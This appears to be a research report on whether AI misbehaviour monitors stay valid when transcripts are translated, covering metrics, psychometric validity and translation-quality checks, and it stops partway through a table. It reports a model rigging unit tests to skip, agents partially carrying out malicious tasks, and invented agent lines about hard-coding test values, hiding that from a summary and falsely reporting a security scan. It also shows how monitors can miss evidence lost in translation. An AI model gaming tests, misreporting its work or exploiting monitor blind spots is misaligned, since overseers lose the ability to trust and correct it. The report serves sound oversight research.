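# Does a Monitor Detect Misbehaviour or Only Translation Quality? Validity Tests for Automated Judges

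## How translation enters a monitor's score

A monitor is a language model or a classifier that reads text written by another AI model and scores it for misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task, deceiving a user or helping with a crime. Developers use monitors because AI systems produce far more text than people can check. The systems work in many languages, but Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) note in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* that researchers still test the safety of AI agents mostly in English. Anyone who wants to know how a monitor performs in Swahili or Korean therefore tends to translate either the English test material or the model's output. The score then depends on the translation as well as the behaviour.

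### Monitors, judges and labels

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a typical monitor. The monitored model was given a half-written code repository and told to make all its unit tests (small programs that check whether other code works) pass. Sometimes it cheated, and in one case it planned and then wrote a function that made the testing software skip every test. The monitor, a general chat model called GPT-4o with a simple prompt, received the model's actions, final output and chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out while working toward an answer. A second version that saw only the actions caught less of the cheating.

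The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) defines a judge as a language model that receives some context, such as an instruction, a response and a rubric, and returns a score, a label, a ranking or a written assessment. A monitor is a judge whose criterion is misbehaviour, but the same model can judge something else if given a different prompt. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a model rate whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Garbled Swahili should score badly on how easy it is to follow, but the garbling should not affect a misbehaviour score as long as the misbehaviour is still visible in the text. Whether that holds for a given monitor is a question of construct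 validity, which is how far evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is meant to measure.

To grade a monitor, researchers need a label for each item, meaning the verdict (misbehaving or benign) that they treat as true. In some of the tests in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers change the model's environment and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change altered the model's behaviour. In others, experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. Researchers can also measure a property of the output directly, such as whether the code games its tests.

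*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes in nine languages. Human annotators passed an agent on a malicious task only if it refused outright, and failed it if it carried out all or part of the task. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The annotators failed them for partial compliance, but some judge models passed them.

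A planted change can reveal the minimum share of answers it caused, but not which ones. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 30% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with a hint pointing to it. The hint then accounts for at least 50 of those 80 points, or 62.5% of the hinted answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore checks whether the monitor flags at least that share of the hinted answers, without labelling each one.

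### Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and AUROC

In an invented example, 100 English transcripts contain misbehaviour and 100 are benign. The monitor flags 90 of the transcripts with misbehaviour and 10 of the benign ones.

- Sensitivity is the share of misbehaving items that the monitor flags: 90/100 = 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of benign items that it leaves alone: 90/100 = 0.90.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label: (90 + 90)/200 = 0.90.

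*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines accuracy as the probability that the monitor's prediction matches the true attribute, so accuracy depends on how common the attribute is. If only 10 transcripts in 1,000 contain misbehaviour, a monitor that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.99 and a sensitivity of zero. This is one reason to prefer a measure like the one in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which multiplies sensitivity by specificity. On that measure, the monitor that never flags anything scores 0 and the monitor in the earlier example scores 0.81.

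When a monitor misses misbehaviour, nobody looks into it. False alarms are less dramatic, but *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that they can lead to needless interventions, higher computing costs and a loss of user trust.

Many monitors return a graded score, say from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an item. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the probability that a random misbehaving item scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counted as half. This equals the fraction of all possible pairs of a misbehaving and a benign item in which the misbehaving item scores higher, again counting ties as half. If the misbehaving items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the benign items score 0.5 and 0.2, the misbehaving item scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except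 0.4 against 0.5, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5. When a monitor returns only yes or no, most of the pairs can be ties, and AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity.

### Where the translation happens

Suppose a team has labelled English transcripts and wants to measure a monitor's performance in Swahili. The easiest method is to machine-translate the transcripts and keep the English labels, but this assumes that every translation still deserves its source's label. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives a counterexample in its rating instructions, where a request to "hotwire a car" is translated as a request to "start a car". The translation is grammatical but no longer implies theft. A monitor that doesn't flag it is correct, but the English label counts this as a miss.

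Careful translation can avoid most of this, at least for some tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) gave a judge 153 records of AI agents at work in eleven languages and compared its verdicts with human verdicts on the English versions. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, stayed at 0.958 or higher. It fell most in Spanish and German, where the judge matched two fewer human verdicts. However, the benchmark grades how well agents perform their tasks, and evidence of misbehaviour may depend on subtler differences in wording than evidence of a finished task.

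Translation can also run in the other direction, as when a developer who trusts the monitor only in English translates a model's Swahili output before the monitor sees it. Nawal and colleagues compared harmfulness labels on answers in lower-resource languages (those with little text on the web) with labels on English translations of the same answers, and the two matched on 72.4% to 94.7% of answers. When they added a second translation system for Igbo and Swahili, all three labels matched on only 60.3% to 85.5%. We cannot tell from a mismatch which label is wrong, because the translation may have dropped the harm or the judge may have overlooked it in the original.

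Other studies found fewer problems with this arrangement. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), a judge gave similar scores to originals and their English translations in most languages. The exception was Zulu, where judging in English made the models look somewhat more willing to endorse limits on rights and pushed more of the scores to the extremes. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) translated every response back into English and judged it again. Its measure of the drawbacks of safety alignment in each language changed little on average, and never by more than 0.07. But the item-by-item correlation between the two rounds of judging was only about 0.8, so a fair number of individual judgments must have shifted and cancelled out. Those shifts matter little when comparing averages, but they are a problem for someone who has to act on one flagged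 transcript.

The developer can skip translation and let the judge read Swahili, but the score then also depends on how well the judge understands Swahili. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked a judge whether English and Swahili answers meant the same, and the judge agreed with a native annotator 95% of the time. In one disagreement, over a remark about age, the English had "they're still learning" and the Swahili had "ni utoto tu", roughly "it is just childishness". The judge called them similar, but the annotator found *utoto* harsher.

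The effect also appears in better-resourced languages. All four judges in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) were most accurate in English, and GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 78.8% to 72.8% in Chinese. Because the Chinese items were converted from English ones, some of that drop may come from the conversion rather than from poor reading of Chinese. When an experiment translates its test items and has a judge read them directly, translation can affect the score both in the conversion and in the judge's reading.

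A transcript may also involve no translation, because the monitored model wrote in Swahili or Korean from the start. The model may have behaved differently from how it behaves in English, and if it did, a different score is correct. Such differences seem to be common. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested two models in ten languages. They attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and non-English verdicts to real differences in what the models wrote, and the rest to the subjectivity of the human evaluators.

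The Korean results that Seah and colleagues report support the same conclusion. Human annotators labelled 239 matched pairs of English and Korean runs. The agent passed only in English in 50 pairs and only in Korean in 9. The Korean institute noticed that agents working in Korean often proceeded without asking for confirmation where agents working in English paused to ask. Because people assigned these labels, an automated judge's weak Korean cannot explain the difference, but the translation of the tasks could explain part of it. In the same exercise, translators sometimes changed a name or a parameter in the task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, which made the tool fail.

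*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, and that their English chains of thought contain more of the habits associated with good reasoning. The chains of thought that a monitor reads may therefore differ between languages even when the final answers agree.

A model's behaviour can also change without any change in its willingness to misbehave. Nawal and colleagues audited answers labelled "non-harmful" from four small models required to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model either said it had difficulty with the language or gave a generic or incoherent answer. The label is accurate for these answers, but a reader who takes it as evidence of good conduct will overrate the model.

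### One accuracy figure, three causes

In the same example, a team machine-translates the 200 invented transcripts into Swahili, keeps the English labels and has the monitor read the translations. The monitor's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The drop has at least three possible explanations.

| What happened | Misbehaving items flagged | Benign items flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
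|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Translation lost the evidence in 25 misbehaving items | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Clumsy wording looks suspicious | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| The judge reads Swahili poorly | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When 25 of the 100 misbehaving items lose their evidence, the monitor flags 70 of the 100 on average. Those 25 now look benign, so the monitor flags them at the benign rate of 10%, which gives 2.5. It flags the other 75 at the usual 90%, which gives 67.5. With clumsy wording, the evidence survives, but odd phrasing makes 20 more benign transcripts look evasive. A judge with poor Swahili misses 10 more misbehaving items and raises 10 more false alarms.

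These problems call for different repairs, and when translation has removed the evidence, the monitor needs none. Relabelling the translations by what they now contain would give 75 misbehaving and 125 benign items. The monitor would correctly classify 67.5 of the misbehaving items and 112.5 of the benign ones, or 180 out of 200, which would bring its accuracy back to 0.90.

Other summary figures barely distinguish lost evidence, clumsy wording and poor reading. AUROC computed from the yes/no verdicts is 0.80 for all three. The product of sensitivity and specificity is 0.63 for the first two and 0.64 for poor reading.

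If the model wrote the Swahili itself, the monitor is harder to assess, because there are no English labels to carry over and often the only figure available is the number of flags. The monitor flagged 100 of 200 transcripts in English. Suppose it flags 120 of 200 in Swahili. It could be working as well as before, with 125 transcripts containing misbehaviour (112.5 correct flags and 7.5 false ones). Or the number containing misbehaviour could still be 100, with the monitor wrongly flagging 30 of the 100 benign transcripts (90 correct flags and 30 false ones).

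So an aggregate score does not identify the cause. Where labels exist, the split between misses and false alarms can narrow it down, because lost evidence lowers sensitivity, clumsy wording lowers specificity, and poor reading lowers both. But causes combine. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites earlier work that found judges more lenient in lower-resource languages, and Seah and colleagues found their judges more lenient than people in most languages, though stricter in Mandarin. If the judge that reads Swahili poorly is also lenient and drops ten flags from each group, its counts fall from 80 and 20 to 70 and 10, exactly the pattern of lost evidence. If it is strict instead and adds ten flags to each group, its counts rise to 90 and 30, the pattern of clumsy wording. A team that sees 70 and 10 can probably rule out clumsy wording as the main cause, but it still has to check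 whether the Swahili text contains the evidence.

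## What it means for a score to measure misbehaviour

Counting misses and false alarms shows how often a monitor is wrong, but not which features of the text affect its score. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s because they also assign scores to things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety.

### Validating an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that construct validation is needed whenever a tester wants to read a score as a measure of an attribute, which they call a construct, that no outside criterion fully defines. Their example is an invented test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Someone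 who only wants to predict sweaty palms can stop there. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic aspiration, since aspiring students might sweat too. In the example, X also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, which fits the claim, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes the critic's reading unlikely.

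*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) cites Messick (1990) and Kane (1992) for the principle that validity lies in how people interpret a score. On this view, one validates an inference from a score, not the test itself. A monitor may support the inference that a particular English transcript contains cheating but not the inference that a model cheats more in Swahili than in English. Kane's title calls this an argument-based approach. For a monitor, the argument might be that the original transcript contained evidence of misbehaviour, the translation preserved it, and the monitor responded to that evidence and not to something else, so a flag means that the model misbehaved. If any step fails, the conclusion no longer follows.

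Cronbach and Meehl argue that the criterion used to check a test can itself be wrong. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test disagrees with that rating, the rating may be the one at fault. Human labels for misbehaviour can be wrong too, so a monitor that disagrees with them is not necessarily mistaken.

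### Reliability

A score can be reliable without being valid. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes both reliability and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait. The methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Running the same judge twice on one transcript therefore tests reliability, but a judge that mistakes a Swahili idiom for evasion will probably make the same mistake on the second run. Comparing the judge's score with the assessment of a person who reads Swahili comes closer to testing validity.

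Zhu shows how easily a reliability figure can mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten items. Zhu had assembled the answers from known parts, so the correct mark for every item was certain. One common reliability coefficient, KR-20, is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²)

where K is the number of checklist items, p is the share of answers credited with a given item, the sum runs over the items, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others. It has no term for the judge.

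On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks, although the judge got 4.72% of the marks wrong. Anyone who reported 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore mostly be describing the answers. In simulations at the same error rate, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality. A lower coefficient in Swahili than in English could likewise mean that the Swahili transcripts are more alike, even if the judge performs the same in both languages.

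The near-match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent of one another, the coefficient would have fallen to about 0.47, but they clustered within particular answers and questions, which raised it back to 0.52. A judge can thus look more consistent because its mistakes are systematic. Cronbach and Meehl similarly warned that high internal consistency may lower validity.

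Compared with the correct marks, the judge was lenient. It credited 10.4% of the items that were absent from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. These rates come from one judge and 13 questions and may not hold elsewhere, but the missing term in the formula is a general problem. Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge itself needs either correct labels or a deliberate change in the scorer, such as using several wordings of the prompt.

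### Two properties, two methods

Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same property, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different properties. Campbell and Fiske ask for both, because every test combines a trait with a method and the method also affects the score. They mention ratings of teachers in which intelligence correlated 0.63 with voice quality. E. L. Thorndike, who discussed these ratings in 1920, thought the correlation unreasonably high and blamed a halo effect, where a rater's general impression of someone affects every rating.

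Their remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For a monitor, the two traits can be misbehaviour and translation quality. In the invented matrix below, people and a model judge each rate the same machine-translated transcripts for both traits. Translation is scored by its faults, so a high number means a bad translation. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself.

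| | Human: misbehaviour | Human: translation faults | Judge: misbehaviour | Judge: translation faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: misbehaviour | (0.90) | | | |
| Human: translation faults | 0.15 | (0.85) | | |
| Judge: misbehaviour | 0.70 | 0.10 | (0.95) | |
| Judge: translation faults | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.95) |

The convergent values, where people and the judge rate the same trait, are 0.70 and 0.65. They must be well above zero and exceed the two values of 0.10, where both the trait and the method differ. They must also exceed the 0.15 and 0.25, where the same rater scored both traits. Campbell and Fiske found that real psychological tests often failed this harder requirement. They also want the traits to be related in the same way whichever method measures them. Two traits give hardly any pattern to compare, so adding a third, such as rudeness, would make the matrix more informative.

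When one rater scores two different traits, the shared method makes the scores correlate more than they would if a different rater scored each trait. Here the judge's two scores correlate 0.25 with each other, but each correlates 0.10 with the human rating of the other trait. In Campbell and Fiske's made-up matrix, the corresponding figures are 0.51 and 0.22.

Suppose the correlation between the judge's two scores were 0.75 instead of 0.25. One explanation is a halo effect, in which the judge forms a general impression of the transcript that affects both ratings. Its misbehaviour score might then correlate 0.45 with human ratings of misbehaviour and 0.10 with human ratings of translation faults. Another explanation is that the judge mistakes translation faults for misbehaviour, in which case its misbehaviour score might correlate 0.20 with human ratings of misbehaviour and 0.60 with human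 ratings of translation faults. The team can't distinguish these cases using the judge's ratings alone, so it needs human ratings of both traits.

Those ratings also have to be independent of the judge. Campbell and Fiske re-examined a study in which staff and teammates rated clinical psychologists. The two groups agreed with each other better than either agreed with the psychologists' self-ratings, but the staff had access to the teammates' ratings, which makes their agreement hard to interpret. The same problem arises if human raters read the judge's explanation before they score a transcript.

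Cronbach and Meehl show how an unwanted correlation limits a test's validity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. The same calculation applies to a monitor whose score correlates 0.40 with translation faults, provided that misbehaviour and translation faults are unrelated in the sample.

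Discriminant evidence is never complete, because a matrix covers only the traits that someone thought to include. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that if two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with a geography quiz, their scores are no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability. According to Kearns, the underlying capabilities that earlier researchers statistically extracted from collections of benchmark scores were often proxies for model size. Kearns's alternative treats size as a separate influence on capabilities, and its estimates predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from size). Similarly, testing whether clumsy wording drives a monitor's scores requires measuring the clumsiness.

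### A monitor that flags only clumsy text

Suppose a monitor ignores misbehaviour and flags a transcript whenever its wording is clumsy, and that 60 of 100 misbehaving transcripts are clumsy but only 30 of 100 benign ones are. This difference could arise if, say, the misbehaving runs contain more technical reasoning, which the translation system handles badly.

If we pair misbehaving and benign transcripts at random, on average only the misbehaving one is clumsy in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, and the monitor ranks these correctly. Only the benign one is clumsy in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of pairs, and the monitor ranks these wrongly. The remaining 46% are ties and count half, so the AUROC is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65, well above chance.

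The table compares this monitor with a weak but genuine one, which flags 70% of misbehaving and 40% of benign transcripts whether or not they are clumsy.

| | Clumsy-text monitor | Weak genuine monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among 60 clumsy misbehaving transcripts | 60 | 42 |
| Flags among 40 clean misbehaving transcripts | 0 | 28 |
| Flags among 30 clumsy benign transcripts | 30 | 12 |
| Flags among 70 clean benign transcripts | 0 | 28 |
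| AUROC, all transcripts | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, clumsy transcripts only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, clean transcripts only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Correlation of flag with misbehaviour | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of flag with clumsiness | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Both monitors have the same overall AUROC and the same correlation with misbehaviour, so convergent evidence alone can't distinguish them. Discriminant evidence can, because the monitors perform differently when clumsy and clean transcripts are analysed separately. The clumsy-text monitor flags every clumsy transcript and no clean ones, so all transcripts within a group get the same score and its AUROC there is 0.5. The weak genuine monitor keeps its AUROC of 0.65 in both groups.

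A monitor can have a high AUROC without measuring misbehaviour. If 90% of the misbehaving transcripts and 10% of the benign ones had been clumsy, the clumsy-text monitor would have reached an AUROC of 0.90. It would also be perfectly reliable, since it gives a transcript the same verdict on every run. But if the team switched to a translation system that removed the clumsiness, the monitor would stop flagging anything, however badly the model behaved.

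Even the weak genuine monitor has passed only a limited test. Similar AUROCs in two groups don't show that equal misbehaviour gets an equal score in every language, a property called measurement invariance. Testing for it requires experiments that vary the misbehaviour and the translation separately.

### When the comparison changes the error

An irrelevant influence on the score does the most damage when it differs between the conditions a team is comparing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) documents one such case, which did not involve translation and led to the withdrawal of a claim made in an earlier version of the paper.

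In the experiment, three AI agents (a planner, a booking agent and an advisor) planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent received everything its teammates wrote. A judge compared the agents' outputs with six true facts about the trip and flagged every fact that was incompatible with any statement in an output. The average rate of flagged facts was 0.289 without messages and 0.554 with full sharing. Rodrigues had taken such an increase to mean that one agent's false belief was spreading to its teammates.

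However, an agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has mentioned a wrong destination without accepting it. The judge's instructions made it count mentions, while the claim about spreading beliefs concerned assertions. Rodrigues therefore had three judges from three companies label the saved outputs again. For each fact, they recorded whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, gave only correct values or didn't address the fact. Any change in mentions is then the sum of the changes in assertions and attributions:

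change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

By the new judges' labels, sharing messages raised the rate of mentions by about 0.20. The rate of assertions fell slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The majority of judges found that 49 of the 50 outputs from the planner and the advisor under full sharing attributed the wrong destination to someone else, and that none asserted it.

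The original judge miscounted more often in the treatment condition, because agents that see each other's mistakes have more mistakes to report. The errors would have cancelled out of the comparison only if they had been equally common in both conditions. Running more trials would have made the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

The re-scoring also has weaknesses. The three judges agreed substantially (0.763, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but Rodrigues notes that this shows reliability, not validity, and no human has yet labelled the outputs. The new estimate is also based on only 10 trials with full sharing. In later runs with 40 trials per condition and different judges, assertions fell by 0.0505 if two judges had to agree on the label, but rose by 0.0161 if either judge's label was enough. So it remains unclear whether sharing messages spreads some false beliefs.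 The case for separating mentions from assertions is stronger, since mentions rose by more than assertions under both rules.

Comparing a monitor's flags in English and Swahili carries the same risk. The difference in flags is the part due to misbehaviour plus the part due to everything else the monitor flags. If the monitor reacts to clumsy wording and machine translation makes the Swahili text clumsier, the Swahili model will look worse behaved than it is.

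### Is "misbehaviour" too loose to validate?

"Misbehaviour" covers gaming a test, lying to a user and helping with a crime, and people disagree about what else belongs on the list, so there may be no single property to measure. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same difficulty with "aggressiveness". If one psychologist means only open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. They answer that a tester has to spell out the meaning clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. The meaning can start out vague and become more precise with research, as the meaning of temperature did after starting from what felt hot. But if predictions about the score keep failing, this suggests that the construct is too loose, and the tester can't go on claiming to measure it.

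In a monitor's case, the rubric has to do this work before anyone scores a transcript. The studies in this report suggest several questions that it should settle:

- Does a plan to cheat count if the model never carries it out?
- Does partial compliance count? Human annotators and some judge models disagreed about this in the exercise that Seah and colleagues report.
- Does the model have to endorse or act on harmful content, or is it enough to mention it? A refusal that names the crime it is refusing to help with would otherwise risk a flag.
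- What happens to answers that are harmless only because the model couldn't cope with the language, like many of those that Nawal and colleagues audited?
- Which features of the wording are irrelevant? If the rubric doesn't say that bad grammar is no evidence of deception, a judge that penalises it hasn't clearly broken any rule.

The definition of misbehaviour has to be the same in every language, or a comparison between languages will mix up differences in behaviour with differences in the definition. The definition also lets us predict how edits to a transcript should affect its score. If grammar is irrelevant, correcting it should not change the score, and if an abandoned plan counts, deleting the plan from an otherwise benign transcript should lower the score.

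Even a careful rubric may group more than one property under the same name. Campbell and Fiske say that when two measures of a trait disagree, one possible reason is that the trait is not a single thing. If people's ratings of test-gaming and of deception hardly correlate, a combined misbehaviour score has no clear meaning, and the team should score the two separately. Cronbach and Meehl likewise ask for separate evidence for each kind of inference drawn from a test. In Swahili, for example, a monitor may detect test-gaming well but deception hardly at all.

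## Translation quality and the errors that change a label

Even a precise rubric doesn't help if the translation has lost the content the rubric covers. Teams often check their translations with a quality measure, but researchers designed most of these measures to compare translation systems. A set of translations can score well on average and still contain a few errors that change a label.

### Adequacy, fluency and translationese

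Adequacy is how fully a translation carries the meaning of its source, and fluency is how natural it sounds in the target language. Suppose the source means "I deleted the file yesterday". A translation that reads like "The file, yesterday I did delete it" is adequate but not fluent. One that means "I will delete the file tomorrow" may be fluent, but it gets the meaning wrong.

Translationese is wording or syntax that marks a text as translated even when the meaning is right, such as an idiom rendered word for word. Professional translators produce it too. A judge may score translated text differently because of it, even though what the monitored model did is unchanged.

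### How people and models score translations

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), human annotators record the type and severity of each error. *XQ-MEval* (2026) explains that a sentence starts with a perfect score and loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. Google's guidelines cap the loss at 25 points per sentence. Two sentences with the same errors should therefore get the same score even if they are in different languages. However, expert annotation is expensive.

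COMET is a model that predicts how people would rate a translation. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), it converts the source, the translation and a human reference translation into numerical representations, and a small network uses these to predict a quality score. A team that has just machine-translated its transcripts has no reference, so it needs quality estimation, which uses only the source and the translation. GEMBA instead prompts a general language model to grade the translation.

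| Measure | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | Source and translation, read by a person | Marked errors and a point deduction |
| COMET | Source, translation and human reference | One score |
| CometKiwi | Source and translation | One score |
| xCOMET | Source and translation, with or without a reference | A score and the spans it treats as errors |
| GEMBA | Source and translation, with or without a reference | A score, or a list of errors in one variant |

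These scores can help a team decide what a person should read. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models translate passages of Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, into English. A panel of stronger models then graded the translations without a reference. The 10% of translations with the worst grades contained 81.6% of the major errors. Other language models had identified those errors using a human translation, but the grades were also the best of five signals when Metzger checked 500 items by hand. A panel no stronger than the translators did clearly worse.

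### Scores for different languages

*XQ-MEval* tests whether average scores can be soundly compared across languages, for example to conclude that Swahili translations are worse than German ones. The researchers had GPT-4o insert major errors into good human translations in nine languages, and native speakers removed the failed attempts. The researchers then combined the remaining errors to make translations with one to five errors each, so that they could compare languages at the same number of errors.

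A metric that treated languages alike would have the same average score in all nine, but the averages differed, and they differed most on the worst translations. With one error per sentence, the standard deviation of the nine COMET averages was 2.5% of their mean, and with five errors it was 7.6%. For xCOMET, the figures were 10% and 29%. The 2022 version of CometKiwi varied least, at 2.4% and 3.8%, but the 2023 version reached 19%.

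The training data is part of the explanation. COMET learns from human ratings of past translation systems, and those systems were better in some languages than in others. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports an experiment that retrained the metric with only the top or bottom 75% of the ratings for one language pair. Its scores for the same translations rose or fell accordingly.

A partial remedy is to standardise the scores within each language:

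z = (score − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that language. Suppose a Swahili translation scores 0.80, where the mean is 0.74 and the standard deviation 0.06, and a German one scores 0.84, where they are 0.86 and 0.04. The Swahili translation is one standard deviation above its mean and the German one is half a standard deviation below, although its raw score is higher. In *XQ-MEval*, standardising raised the rank correlation between COMET's scores and the predetermined quality of individual translations from 0.42 to 0.48.

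The mean and standard deviation there came from translations with known numbers of errors. If a team instead standardised each language's scores using its own transcripts in that language, every language would average zero, which would hide any real difference in quality between languages.

### Average quality and label preservation

A translation is label-preserving if the translated text deserves the same misbehaviour label as its source. Translation quality and label preservation are related, but either can fail without the other, as two invented lines from agent transcripts show.

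In one transcript, the agent writes, "The test still fails. I'll hard-code the expected value so it passes, and I won't mention this in the summary." A clumsy translation, put back into English word for word, reads, "Test still it is failing. The value expected I will write by hand so it pass, and this in summary I will not it mention." The translation keeps both signs of misbehaviour, the plan to hard-code the value and the plan to leave this out of the summary.

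In the other transcript, the agent writes, "I did not run the security scan, but I will report that it passed." The translation is fluent, but it omits the "not" and turns the lie into an honest report that means "I ran the security scan, and I will report that it passed."

Suppose both transcripts are 50 sentences long. The clumsy translation has two minor errors in every sentence and loses 100 MQM points, or 2 per sentence. The fluent one has one major error and loses 5 points, or 0.1 per sentence. Filtering out low-quality translations would discard the clumsy transcript, whose label is still right, and keep the fluent one, whose label is now wrong. An error can also add misbehaviour that was not in the original, for example by dropping the "not" from "I should not delete the logs".

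In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) measured translation quality and label preservation on the same data. They machine-translated seven English benchmarks into 11 languages and asked a judge, Gemma-3-12B, to compare each translation with its source. The judge decided that 99.6% preserved the intent or the mathematical content. For 1,213 safety prompts, the same judge also labelled each version as harmful or benign without seeing the others. The translation's label matched the English one only 92.6% of the time, and 6.7% of the prompts labelled harmful in English were labelled benign in translation.

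The truth could be nearer to either figure. Judges tend to be lenient when they see a translation next to its source, which would inflate the 99.6%. The 92.6% includes the judge's mistakes, since it agreed with the original dataset labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts and about 87% of the translations. If its mistakes in the two languages were independent, its labels for the two versions would match only about 78% of the time even if every translation were perfect (0.887 × 0.867 for both right, plus 0.113 × 0.133 for both wrong). The actual match was higher because the judge often repeats its mistakes. Al Sahili and colleagues use the drop in accuracy between English and the translations, at most 3.5 points, as a rough indication of how many labels changed, but they had no verified human labels to check it against.

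The labels matched for 99.2% of prompts in a set of plainly harmful requests, but for only about 90% in two sets built around borderline cases. Many agent transcripts are probably closer to the borderline cases, because the evidence of misbehaviour may be one sentence about a test or a log file.

Average quality also poorly predicted which languages had problems. Bengali had the highest mean CometKiwi score of the 11 languages, at 0.86, but 8.5% of its harmful prompts turned benign, nearly the highest share. That share may be high because the judge reads Bengali less well, and CometKiwi scores aren't comparable across languages. Still, a team that used the scores to decide which languages to check first would have checked Bengali last.

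### Opposite sentences with the same translation

In *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, Wang and Hu (2026) describe a way to prove that some negations have been lost in translation, without a judge or a bilingual reader. They took premises from ACCORD, an English benchmark of commonsense questions, and reversed each one by adding or removing a "not". They then translated the two versions separately. If both came out as the same text, which they call a collision, at least one translation had to be wrong, because one sentence can't mean both that a refrigerator causes ham to cook and that it doesn't.

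The test covered 710 pairs in five languages and used three translation models. The models produced 63, 113 and 67 collisions in Swahili (9% to 16% of the pairs), and 1, 5 and 0 in Spanish.

Wang and Hu then ran the collisions through four automatic checks. They set each check's threshold so that at least 90 of 100 human translations of ordinary sentences passed. They then compared each copy of the translation with its own English source. If both copies passed, the check had accepted at least one wrong translation. The table shows the results for the 113 Swahili collisions. It also gives each check's AUROC for telling correct Swahili translations from two kinds of mismatch: a translation of a different sentence, and a correct translation with a "not" added to its English source.

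| Check | What it compares | Collisions where both copies passed | AUROC, other sentence | AUROC, added "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip inference | Whether the source and a translation back into English imply each other | 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Direct inference | Whether the source and the Swahili imply each other | 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
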